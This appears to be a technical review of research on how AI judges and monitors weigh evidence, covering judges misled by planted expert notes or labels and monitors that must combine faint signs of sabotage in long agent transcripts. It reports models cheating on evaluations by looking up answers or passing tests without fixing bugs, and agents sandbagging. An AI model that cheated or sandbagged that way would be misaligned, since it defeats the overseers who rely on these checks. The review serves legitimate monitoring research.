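*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that should be harder to mislead because they could inspect the work they were judging. They received the full record of an agent's run and could run code, query databases and open files. The runs came from five collections of tasks, including database work, web research and software repair. Automatic checks established which runs had succeeded.

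Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority as its verdict. They then added a sentence stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and determined "with confidence" that it had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet, whichever contradicted the judge's verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times.

The sentence overturned some correct verdicts for every judge in every collection, and 40% in the worst case. It overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts across all five collections. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

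In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. With and without the expert's note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there. Without the note, it declared the run a success with 99% confidence. With the note, it wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and declared the run a failure with 70% confidence. If we take these numbers at face value, the judge's belief in success fell from 99% to 30%, a change of 23.6 dB. One opinion justifies a change that large only if the expert is right about 99.6% of the time, and the judge had no evidence that the expert was that reliable.

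Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of possible errors, then counting how many more errors it reported after reading different notes. Asserting an error in the note had a much larger effect than asking the judge to check for one. The effect grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". It was largest when the claim came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from another model judge. Naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

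In four of the five collections, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success. A note in the opening instructions or at the end of the run had about twice the effect of the same note in the middle.

Three models then compared the judges' reasoning with and without the note. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. They attributed 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals to overtrust, in which the judge investigated much as before and reached the correct conclusion, but then gave the note too much weight and overruled itself. The smaller open judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason to agree with the note.

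The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts somewhat more often when they took more steps, with a correlation of about 0.2. Brown and colleagues suggest that these judges use the extra steps to justify the note. But finding a contradiction can also lead a judge to take more steps, and difficult cases take longer anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that extra steps make a judge easier to mislead.

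When a note contradicted Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first verdict, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced how often it switched to the wrong one from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced how often a correct note led it to fix a wrong first verdict, from 30% to 12%. At these rates, the warning improves overall accuracy only if the judge is right by itself more than about 58% of the time. Notes in real use won't always contradict the judge, so the threshold there could differ.

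### Labels that the reasons never mention

The judge in the database example at least admitted that it was deferring to the expert. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found cues that changed verdicts without appearing in the judges' reasons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to questions from the website Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. The judges chose the first text this often:

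| Judge and texts | First text labelled 2025 | First text labelled 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

The two numbers in each row should be the same if the labels make no difference. With only 100 pairs, chance could explain the gap in the last row, but not the 30-point gap in the first.

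Authorship labels also shifted the models' choices. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other answer to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other story to a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap.

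The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the judges may have written their explanations to fit choices they had already made. A recent date can be a good reason to prefer a factual answer, because knowledge changes. But if a judge relied on the date, someone who read only its explanation couldn't know that, or object that the date was wrong.

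### Locking in the evidence first

One possible remedy is to make the judge record the evidence before it chooses. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a procedure in which the judge writes notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, and then scores the summaries from those notes alone. It can't change the notes once they are written.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the two summaries they compared were paraphrases of each other, written by the same model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarizing software. In the most relevant test, the researchers asked for a verdict, then swapped the labels and asked again.

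The judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts when they answered directly, and 76–82% when they also had to consider criteria such as accuracy and fluency. With locked notes, they changed only 5–22%.

Locking the notes did not hide the labels, however. In the printed prompt, the labels appear beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so the first labels could have influenced the notes before they were locked and the labels changed. A judge with biased notes would then repeat the bias consistently.

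As in the tests of answer order, ties may account for much of the improvement. When the researchers showed judges equivalent summaries without labels, those that answered directly almost never declared a tie, while those with locked notes did so for 82–94% of pairs. Locking therefore improved judgments of equivalent summaries, but this doesn't show that it helps a judge recognise the better of two unequal ones. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. In a separate test with reversed labels, the direct judges hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured, so locking had little to improve.

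### How much of its own view a model keeps

A more precise test measures the model's own view before it sees the cue. Kawada and Kellis do this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, with twelve open models and more than ten million trials. The models solved problems rather than judging other systems' work, and a user or a tool, such as a calculator, proposed an answer. The researchers describe the result with what they call the evidence-integration law:

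probability after ∝ (probability before)^w × exp(tilt)

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities of all possible answers are then rescaled to add up to 1. The tilt is the push that the message gives to the proposed answer, and it is zero for every other answer. The number w, which the paper writes as 1 + a, is the weight that the model leaves on its own prior view. Comparing the proposed answer with any other answer gives a simpler form:

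log-odds after = w × log-odds before + tilt

When w = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the tilt is the message's weight of evidence. When w is below 1, the model gives less weight to its prior probability, the one it assigned before the message, than Bayes' rule would.

The paper uses the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator that reports 137. Suppose a model first considers 127 a hundred times as probable as 137, a difference of 20 dB, and the calculator's report is worth 12 dB in favour of 137. A Bayesian reader would still favour 127 by 8 dB, or about 6 to 1. A model with w = 0.4 keeps only 8 of its original 20 dB, so after the report it favours 137 by 4 dB, or about 2.5 to 1.

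In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Measured separately by source, it was between 0.30 and 0.85 for an answer from a user and between 0.00 and 0.44 for an answer from a tool. When w is 0.00, the model's earlier preference between the answers has no effect.

The tilts were large too, at roughly 30 to 156 dB. A large tilt can be justified when the evidence is an exact number, because a faulty source could have given many other wrong numbers. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, its report is worth 39.5 dB, but the largest tilts are much harder to justify.

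Wrong answers were most persuasive when they matched a mistake the model was already likely to make. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but other wrong answers of similar size only 6% of the time. A Bayesian reader would also be more easily persuaded of something it already found probable. But a judge could therefore be especially easy to mislead if the agent it checks is built on a similar model and makes the same mistakes.

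If each message multiplies the weight of everything before it by w, the discount compounds, and the original view keeps a weight of only wⁿ after n messages. In tests with two messages, the later one counted more, as the law predicts. Nobody has tested whether the law also holds for a long series of weak signs. If it did and w were 0.5, the fifty signs of sabotage would add at most 1.6 dB in total, and the prior of 1 in 10,000 would have almost no influence after ten signs. The model would put the probability of sabotage at about 59% after both ten and fifty signs, while the correct probabilities are 0.06% after ten and 48% after fifty.

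### Rejecting an answer and then using it

The same models often adopted answers that they could recognise as wrong. In one set of problems, the models had to assign "true" or "false" to several variables so that a list of conditions held. The researchers proposed assignments that broke at least one condition, and all twelve models adopted them 93–100% of the time. When asked separately to check the same assignments, with room to write out their work, eleven of the models rejected 90–100% of them. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them, even though it adopted all of them when answering.

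Kawada and Kellis could tell from one Llama model's internal numbers whether it judged an answer valid, but changing those numbers hardly affected its decision. The corresponding change did affect Gemma's decision, so models differ in how much they use their own validity judgments. The Llama result resembles GPT-5.5's failure to use its knowledge that two medical papers shared a trial.

Some of the gap probably arises because the models answered without checking. In later problems from physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens they had for working. Gemma 4 31B wrote more. It adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer briefly, 45% when its working was short, and 21% when its working was long.

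The weaker models also lost little by adopting a wrong assignment, because they could rarely find a valid one themselves. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the problems unaided, so its failure to reject a wrong assignment doesn't show that it believed the assignment was right.

### When following the cue is rational

An expert who has reviewed a run usually knows something about it, and a low earlier score often means the answer was weak, so a judge should give both some weight. In most of these experiments, the prompt presented a false or random cue as genuine, so even an ideal reasoner would have followed it to some extent.

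*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) measured both the benefit and the harm of following a cue. The judges had to detect when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Judges received the title, date and abstract of both documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, all four judges caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The record also reduced false alarms about older documents that were still in force, from 8 out of 48 to 0 for GPT-5.5.

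The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The judges caught this many of the 24:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
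| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A judge can reasonably follow an official record if nothing suggests that the record has gaps. Once it knows about the gaps, it should give the record less weight but still use it. Here the record listed every valid document and half of the outdated ones as in force, so being listed as in force had a likelihood ratio of 2, or 3 dB, in favour of the document being valid.

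After the warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught almost exactly as many outdated citations as they had without a record, and their false alarms returned to the earlier numbers, 8 and 6 out of 48. They seem to have stopped using the record instead of combining it with the documents. Two judges fit this pattern less closely: Claude Opus 4.5 had slightly fewer false alarms than without a record, and Gemma 4 26B still mostly followed the record.

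Shah and colleagues don't rule out that deference was rational when the judge had no warning. Neither do Brown and colleagues, whose judges couldn't have known that the expert was wrong. The calculation for the database run shows only that the judge's trust in that expert was implausibly high. The random scores used by Kapetanovic and colleagues don't rule out rational deference either, although it is hard to explain as careful use of evidence that GPT-4.1 treated a 1.0 and a 3.9 alike on the creative writing task.

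The test of w comes closest to closing this gap. A model's trust in a calculator should affect only the tilt, and its earlier odds should still count in full. A Bayesian reader could show a lower w if it believed that the source tended to make the same mistakes it does, because agreement on a typical mistake would then be weaker evidence. But a calculator is less likely than a person to share a language model's mistakes, and the models discounted their own view more for tools than for users, so shared mistakes don't seem to explain the result.

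### The missing test

None of these studies compares one strong cue with many weak ones of equal total weight. The evidence against the cue was either strong by itself, like a database query that settles the question, or of unknown weight. A judge that follows an expert in such a test may simply give expert opinion too much weight. An experimenter would have to make the two sides equal in total weight to show that the judge neglects weak evidence in favour of a striking cue, and no study appears to have done this.

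Such a test could tell apart three decision rules that psychologists have described. According to *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), a person using Take The Best decides by the most valid cue that distinguishes the options, one using Tallying counts the cues on each side, and one using Weighted Additive adds up the cues, weighted by their validity. Suppose the prior is even, and a record contains the fifty signs of sabotage and one audit result that counts 39.6 dB towards honesty. Take The Best gives honesty, Tallying gives sabotage by fifty to one, and Weighted Additive gives a tie.

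Large numbers of items can also mislead models, so it isn't obvious whether they would give too much weight to one striking cue or to the rest of the evidence. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models read favourable and unfavourable statements about two groups. They tended to prefer the group with more statements in seven of eight settings, even though a smaller share of its statements was favourable.

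*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gives some evidence that strong cues sway models. It inserted strong or weak misleading findings of the same type and format into medical cases. The strong findings lowered final diagnostic accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points, and their effect persisted after the models had seen all the original evidence. But the experiment didn't set one strong finding against many weak ones.

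The test would also need cues with known weights. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that a reasoner who is unsure how reliable its cues are can be right to stop after a few of the best ones. Putting the likelihood ratios in the prompt would remove this reason for stopping early, but a strong reasoning model would probably just do the arithmetic. A more realistic version could use findings whose weights the experimenters have estimated from outcomes but not revealed to the model. The biology data of Igoe and colleagues might be suitable, since each hypothesis comes with a set of findings and a known result.

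## Can model monitors combine faint signs across a long record?

A monitor may have to judge a long record in which no single sign looks decisive, like the one with fifty signs of sabotage. Monitors often notice a single clear failure, though they disagree about how serious it is. No published test appears to show whether they can combine dozens of independent faint signs. The closest test uses records of only five to ten steps, and every model tested did worse than people.

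### What a monitor reads and returns

A monitor usually reads a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as a log of the task instructions, the agent's comments and reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. The monitor returns a score, often with reasons.

Some monitor scores estimate how likely it is that something is wrong, and others estimate how harmful it is. Faint signs should together raise the estimated likelihood, not the estimated harm, so combining them requires the first kind of score.

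The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses confidence scores to detect when models cheat in its tests, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. Three models read each transcript, along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each kind of cheating it finds, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the three scores and counts a case as detected if the average is at least 5.

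The system found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by looking up the answer online, and one in which o3 did the same. It also found that o4-mini passed the tests for five of 498 programming tasks without properly fixing the bug. People checked every successful case that CAISI reported, but the system may have missed others.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, early versions of the model monitors flagged too much on purpose, because people could discard false alarms but might never find what the monitors had missed. The monitors raised fewer false alarms about unintended solutions once they had the intended solution.

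In many of these cases, a few messages, such as a command that downloads the answer, are enough to decide the case. CAISI's average combines three opinions about the same evidence. Averaging is reasonable for that, but it doesn't add up faint signs from different parts of a transcript. Each model has to do that itself while reading.

The UK's AI Security Institute also combines manual review with model monitors. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported the institute's warning that future models may be better at hiding what they do.

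### The highest score or the sum

A developer can also split a record into segments, have a model score each one, and join the scores by a fixed rule. If the scores are likelihood ratios, two simple rules are:

highest-score rule: score of the record = largest likelihood ratio of any segment

summing rule: score of the record = sum of the weights of all segments, in decibans

If each of the fifty signs of sabotage is in its own segment, the highest-score rule gives the record a ratio of 1.2, the same as a record with a single sign. The summing rule gives it 39.6 dB, which leads to the correct probability of 48%.

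The highest-score rule works well when one place contains the whole fault. In *FLARE* (2026), a model marks suspicious pieces of faulty code so that another model can repair it. Scoring each line by its most suspicious piece, instead of the average of its pieces, raised the share of problems solved from 59.4% to 65.1% on one test and from 62.5% to 69.7% on another. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum also beat the average at detecting statements that a model had made up, in all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

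Both papers compare the highest score with an average. Averaging dilutes one strong sign among many innocent pieces. A sum of weights wouldn't, as long as the innocent pieces get the right weights.

### Small errors grow with the record

Getting those weights right is hard. Suppose a scorer overstates the likelihood ratio of every innocent segment by 5%. That is an error of 0.2 dB, far too small to notice in one segment, but the summing rule adds it once per segment:

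| Error in each segment | Total error over 50 segments | Total error over 500 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% too high | 10.6 dB | 106 dB |
| Random, typically 1 dB either way | about 7 dB | about 22 dB |

The constant error inflates the odds of sabotage about 11-fold over 50 segments and about 40 billion-fold over 500, at which point the monitor would be practically certain that every honest agent was a saboteur. The random errors are five times as large per segment, but they partly cancel. A scorer that is always 5% too low makes an equally serious error in the other direction, which over 500 segments would outweigh even overwhelming evidence of sabotage.

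The highest-score rule also gets worse as the record gets longer, but more slowly. If an innocent segment has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, 50 independent segments have a 5% chance of setting off at least one, and 500 have a 39% chance. A higher threshold can reduce these false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more guilty segments.

Developers can check whether a scorer's likelihood ratios are all wrong by the same factor, because correct ratios average exactly 1 across innocent segments. For example, if a sign appears in half of innocent segments and has a ratio of 1.2 when present and 0.8 when absent, the ratios average 1. If the error is constant and the scorer's ratios average 1.05 on innocent segments, each ratio is 5% too high, and the developer can correct it by dividing by 1.05.

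However, the correction must leave an error below 0.14% per segment to keep the odds within a factor of two over 500 segments. If the ratios vary as much as in this example, estimating their average that precisely takes about 20,000 independent innocent segments, or 40 records of this length. Innocent records are easy to collect, but the correction fails if the agent gets a new kind of task on which the scorer's error is different.

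### Learning the ratio from finished runs

Another solution is to learn from finished runs how much the scores are worth together. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, did this for agents that answer questions and solve mathematical problems. After every step, a model called a verifier estimates how likely the agent is to succeed. The method then calculates:

running ratio = probability of all scores so far if the agent fails / probability of the same scores if it succeeds

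To estimate the running ratio, the researchers train a simple classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores so far. They then divide the classifier's odds of failure by the odds before any scores, which is Bayes' rule rearranged. Because the classifier uses the scores together, the method doesn't have to treat them as independent and can avoid counting the same evidence twice.

If the running ratio were exact, it would also solve the problem of alarms set off by a few harmless items in a row, because it would reach 20 in at most one successful run in 20, however long the runs were. But the ratios are estimates, and alarms based on this guarantee exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets in the main comparison. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate set of successful runs and record the highest ratio each one reaches. They use these values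 to choose an alarm threshold that, very probably, no more than the permitted share of successful runs will exceed.

They compared this with other ways of using the same verifier's scores. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, when they permitted false alarms in 40% of successful runs:

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm based on the verifier's unadjusted scores | 60% | 84% |
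| Alarm based on the single worst score, with an adjusted threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Running ratio, with an adjusted threshold | 31% | 78% |

The second row is in effect the highest-score rule. The running ratio caught more than twice as many failures as that rule, but it also raised more false alarms. An alarm from the running ratio multiplies the odds of failure by 2.5, compared with 3 for an alarm from the highest-score rule. The running ratio therefore misses fewer failures, but its alarms are no more reliable.

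Each verifier score already judges the whole run so far, so this isn't quite a test of adding up segments. The method also needs examples of both failure and success. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred finished runs were enough, but if sabotage occurs in one record in 10,000, collecting even a hundred natural examples would take a million records.

### Reading the whole record or one segment at a time

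Monitors miss more in very long records than in short ones, which is a reason to have them read segments. A small experiment in 2026 compared the two approaches on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-4.1 mini gave each of 553 transcripts, which were up to 150,000 tokens long, a score from 0 to 100. It read each transcript both whole and in segments of 20 messages, and the highest segment score became the transcript's score for the second method. The agent behaved normally in 293 transcripts and sandbagged in the rest, meaning it did worse than it could have.

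When the model read transcripts in segments, it caught cases that it missed when it read them whole. It caught about 93% of the missed cases where the agent left part of the task unsolved, 86% where the agent pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% where the agent refused to do the work. Reading the whole worked better for only one transcript.

The experiment used one small, older model, one segment length and one alarm threshold, and most of the agents were sandbagging because they had been instructed to. It also tested only one rule, taking the highest score. That rule's success suggests that a short stretch of messages often contained enough evidence by itself, although nobody measured this.

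Neither way of reading caught any of the 70 transcripts in two other categories, one of which consisted of agents that gave up when they could have continued. These transcripts scored close to zero, so adding up segment scores would hardly have helped. This would be a common problem with faint signs, because a single sign changes a very low probability too little to show on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100. For the summing rule to work, the monitor has to return the weight of each segment instead of an overall suspicion score.

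*SAFARI*, a system for finding out why an agent failed, has a model search the record, read the parts it chooses, and save its findings in a memory. The model doesn't have to read the record in fixed segments or all at once. How it combines the evidence then depends on what it looks up and how it uses its notes.

### Where the evidence of failure lies

Whether a monitor needs to add up faint signs depends partly on how evidence is spread over real records. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied this in failed customer-service chats, other conversations and agent runs. Three language models read each complete record and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Depending on the dataset, only 4.7–11.3% of turns had an average rating of at least 4. The first such turn came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the record. People who rated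 50 of the records found a similar pattern.

The other turns may still contain evidence, because a turn with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would probably get a low rating even if it were one of fifty such turns. The failures were also ordinary ones, such as unsolved customer problems and wrong commands, and deliberate misconduct may leave a different pattern.

The researchers then built a small monitor that learns which turns matter, using only the information that a run failed or succeeded. While learning, it pools the turns like this:

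risk of the record = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_T s_T

Here s is a turn's risk score, and a is the share of attention that turn gets. The shares add up to 1, so the record's risk can never be higher than that of its riskiest turn. If a record has fifty turns, each with a risk of 0.1, its risk is also 0.1. This rule lies between averaging the scores and taking the highest one, and it can't combine weak signs into a high risk score.

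The finished monitor combines the largest contributions so far with a separate prediction based on the whole text. With the same simple alarm rule, its best accuracy on the customer-service chats was 81.3%, compared with 69.5% for the separate prediction alone. The gain was smaller on AppWorld, where agents use apps to complete tasks, from 74.8% to 76.8%.

Baidya and colleagues also compared the system with large language models that estimated the chance of failure after every turn. Their system, using a learned rule for when to raise an alarm, reached 78.8% on AppWorld, against 78.5% for the best language model. The language model did slightly better on ALFWorld, where agents carry out household tasks described in text, with 96.6% against 94.3%. The small monitor cost less than a thousandth as much per decision as GPT-5.2, and its alarms balanced accuracy and speed better on all five datasets.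 It seems well suited to failures that a few turns reveal, but the results give little evidence about failures with no such turns.

### Severe and lenient monitors

A monitor that finds the evidence may still give it the wrong weight. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety company Apollo Research, tested 16 models on 2,904 transcripts of coding agents. Apollo had inserted one failure, such as an exposed password, an unauthorised deletion or an ignored instruction, into each of a set of real coding sessions. It told the models which kind of failure to look for, but not what it had inserted or where. The models rated the failure's severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

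Some models were consistently more severe than others. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed real data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, after correctly noting that such tokens are public anyway. The table compares some of the ratings with the reference score, which Apollo Research treats as approximately correct:

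| Monitor | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would report both agents and Claude Opus 4.8 would report neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected that the agent had run the pipeline without permission, but gave this too little weight because the run had finished without errors and the system was internal. Apollo Research found that Claude models often discounted violations this way, especially when the work seemed local or the action was only planned.

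Thinking mode improved the smaller models' rankings but barely changed the largest models' rankings. Apollo Research suggests that the required written justification already gave the larger models most of the benefit of reasoning.

The reference scores are the study's main weakness. They come from a series of language models that had information about the inserted failure and reviewed each other's scores. People at Apollo Research checked 100 of the scores and agreed with 99, but a monitor still does well by matching other language models, so it gets credit for any mistake it shares with them. The study also doesn't test whether monitors can add up faint signs, because it measures severity and each transcript was built around one failure.

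### Asking several monitors

Averaging scores from different models matched the reference more closely than averaging repeated scores from one model. Repetition evens out a model's random variation but not its severity or leniency, whereas a severe model can partly offset a lenient one. Apollo Research measured how closely each ranking agreed with the reference, where 1 means the same order. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.90, and the best group of three, which also included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.92. This small gain may be overstated, because Apollo Research chose the best group using the same data it used for the comparison. A group of models may also match the reference better simply because several models produced the reference.

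Offsetting errors would matter much more under the summing rule. If one monitor overstated every likelihood ratio by 5% and another understated every one by 5%, a closer match than real monitors would have, averaging their weights would leave an error of less than 3 dB over 500 segments, compared with 106 dB for the first monitor alone.

The monitors' weights should be averaged rather than added, because all the monitors read the same evidence. Adding the weights from three monitors would count each of the fifty signs three times and give 119 dB instead of 39.6 dB. Agreement between monitors is some further evidence that they read the signs correctly, but how much depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

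They often do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors. The formula for dependent reports then gives the number of independent judges that each group is worth:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
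| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the group more independent, but this didn't make up for their poorer judgment, and the majority vote of all eleven models was less accurate than that of the three strong ones.

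Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made a mistake on 3% of the pairs, every judge would appear to be about 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, close to the measured value. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

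Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had a better check on the labels because 100 people had labelled each item. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

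These results seem less favourable to groups of models than Apollo Research's do, probably because the tasks differ. When judges score on a ten-point scale, much of the error comes from judges being too harsh or too lenient overall, which averaging can reduce. When judges choose between fixed answers, the remaining errors tend to fall on the same difficult items, so another vote adds little.

### Tests without a decisive step

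*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that most safety tests of language models judge one turn at a time and don't measure how risk builds up over a conversation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a test in which no single step is decisive. It contains 1,000 descriptions of people or agents carrying out a task step by step, half of which involve a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. For example, a university publishes its admission criteria, changes how much each one counts, and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is normal, but together they may suggest a plan to favour applicants with ties to certain professors.

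The score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unethical cases caught, and 1 is perfect:

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 0.80 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.59 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained to detect unsafe text | 0.22 |

The gap between people and the best models is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. People rated only a fifth of the cases, and the researchers excluded raters who did very badly. The rest agreed with each other only moderately.

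With thinking mode on, Qwen3-30B missed 52% of the unethical cases, up from 27%. The researchers often found in the Qwen models' reasoning that a model had judged each step separately and overlooked the pattern, or had trusted a step because it followed a formal procedure. Such a model fails to combine evidence in much the same way as the highest-score rule does. But thinking also brought the Qwen models' estimates of the probability of an unethical outcome closer to people's estimates.

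F1 also doesn't show how the monitors would perform when misconduct is rare. In a version of the test where 8% of cases were unethical, GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. If only one case in 10,000 were unethical and Gemma's error rates stayed the same, about one in 1,600 of its alarms would be real.

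*PreAct-Bench* still differs from the fifty signs. GPT-5-mini wrote the cases, and nobody knows the likelihood ratio of any step. Models did better when individual steps looked more suspicious, so some of their success came from single suspicious steps. The steps also belong to one plan, so together they may be much stronger evidence than the sum of their separate weights. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising a familiar kind of scheme, without being able to add up fifty unrelated signs.

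## What makes models pool evidence better?

Moving the addition into a program does nothing for a monitor that overlooked the skipped test, and a model that averages its evidence gains little from reading more carefully. A remedy has to match the step that fails. The table sorts the main remedies by step, including several from the experiments above:

| Remedy | What it mainly repairs | Main weakness |
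|---|---|---|
| Reading a record in segments | Finding | Loses signs that mean something only together |
| Training on a proper scoring rule | Weighing | The skill may not carry over to new kinds of evidence |
| Asking several models | Individual errors in weighing | Leaves the errors that the models share |
| Telling the model to count each source once | Double counting | Discards evidence when reports are partly independent |
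| Thinking mode | Combining | Runs out of room on long lists |
| Adding with a program | Combining | Depends entirely on the weights it receives |
| Training on a Bayesian reasoner's answers | Weighing and combining | Tested only on small models and similar tasks |

Using a program to add up the evidence works very well when the items are alike and easy to label. With real, mixed evidence, it can do worse than the model's own judgment, because exact addition doesn't correct errors in the weights.

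### The ledger method

Some recent systems have a model judge one item at a time and leave the total to a program, much as a bookkeeper enters amounts in a ledger. A full version of this ledger method has five steps, and each rests on an assumption:

1. Score each item separately. The model sees the question and one item, and reports how strongly the item supports each hypothesis. This assumes that an item means the same alone as it does beside the others.
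2. Convert the scores to weights. A fixed table assigns a weight to each score. This assumes that a given score stands for about the same weight in every case.
3. Discount dependence. Items that share a source count once, or count for less. This assumes that the model or the developer knows which items share a source and how closely they are tied.
4. Add with a program. The program adds the discounted weights to the prior log-odds. This assumes that the discount has removed all the double counting, that missing signs have entries too, and that the hypothesis stays the same throughout the record.
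5. Calibrate on known cases. The developer compares the totals with outcomes and corrects the table. This assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, built a system of this kind for forecasts and web research. For each item, a model labels how well it supports each possible answer and names the item's original source. The program converts the labels to likelihoods, keeps one item per source, and combines the remaining likelihoods with a prior. A model that supplies the prior must not be shown the evidence, or the evidence would count twice. The system can also query the model about the same item several times and give that item less weight if the responses disagree.

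Given the same evidence, using a program to compute the forecast did better than a single prompt containing everything on most measures of accuracy and calibration. The result is also easier to check, because the program can leave out one item and recompute the forecast to show how much that item contributed. A person reviewing a monitor's alarm could use this to find which log entries caused it.

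Converting scores to weights is hard because a model's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) instead sorts the model's readings by features that anyone can check, such as whether the source was long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the text. Past outcomes can then show how often each kind of reading is right.

Wu also shows that a program can give the same score to cases with very different probabilities if it adds points for positive findings but ignores sources without them. Suppose a problem has a prior of 20%, and a model reports it from 90% of sources if it exists and from 20% if it doesn't. Each report adds 6.5 dB, and each source without a report subtracts 9.0 dB. Two reports from three sources then give a probability of 39%, while two reports from six sources give about 0.1%.

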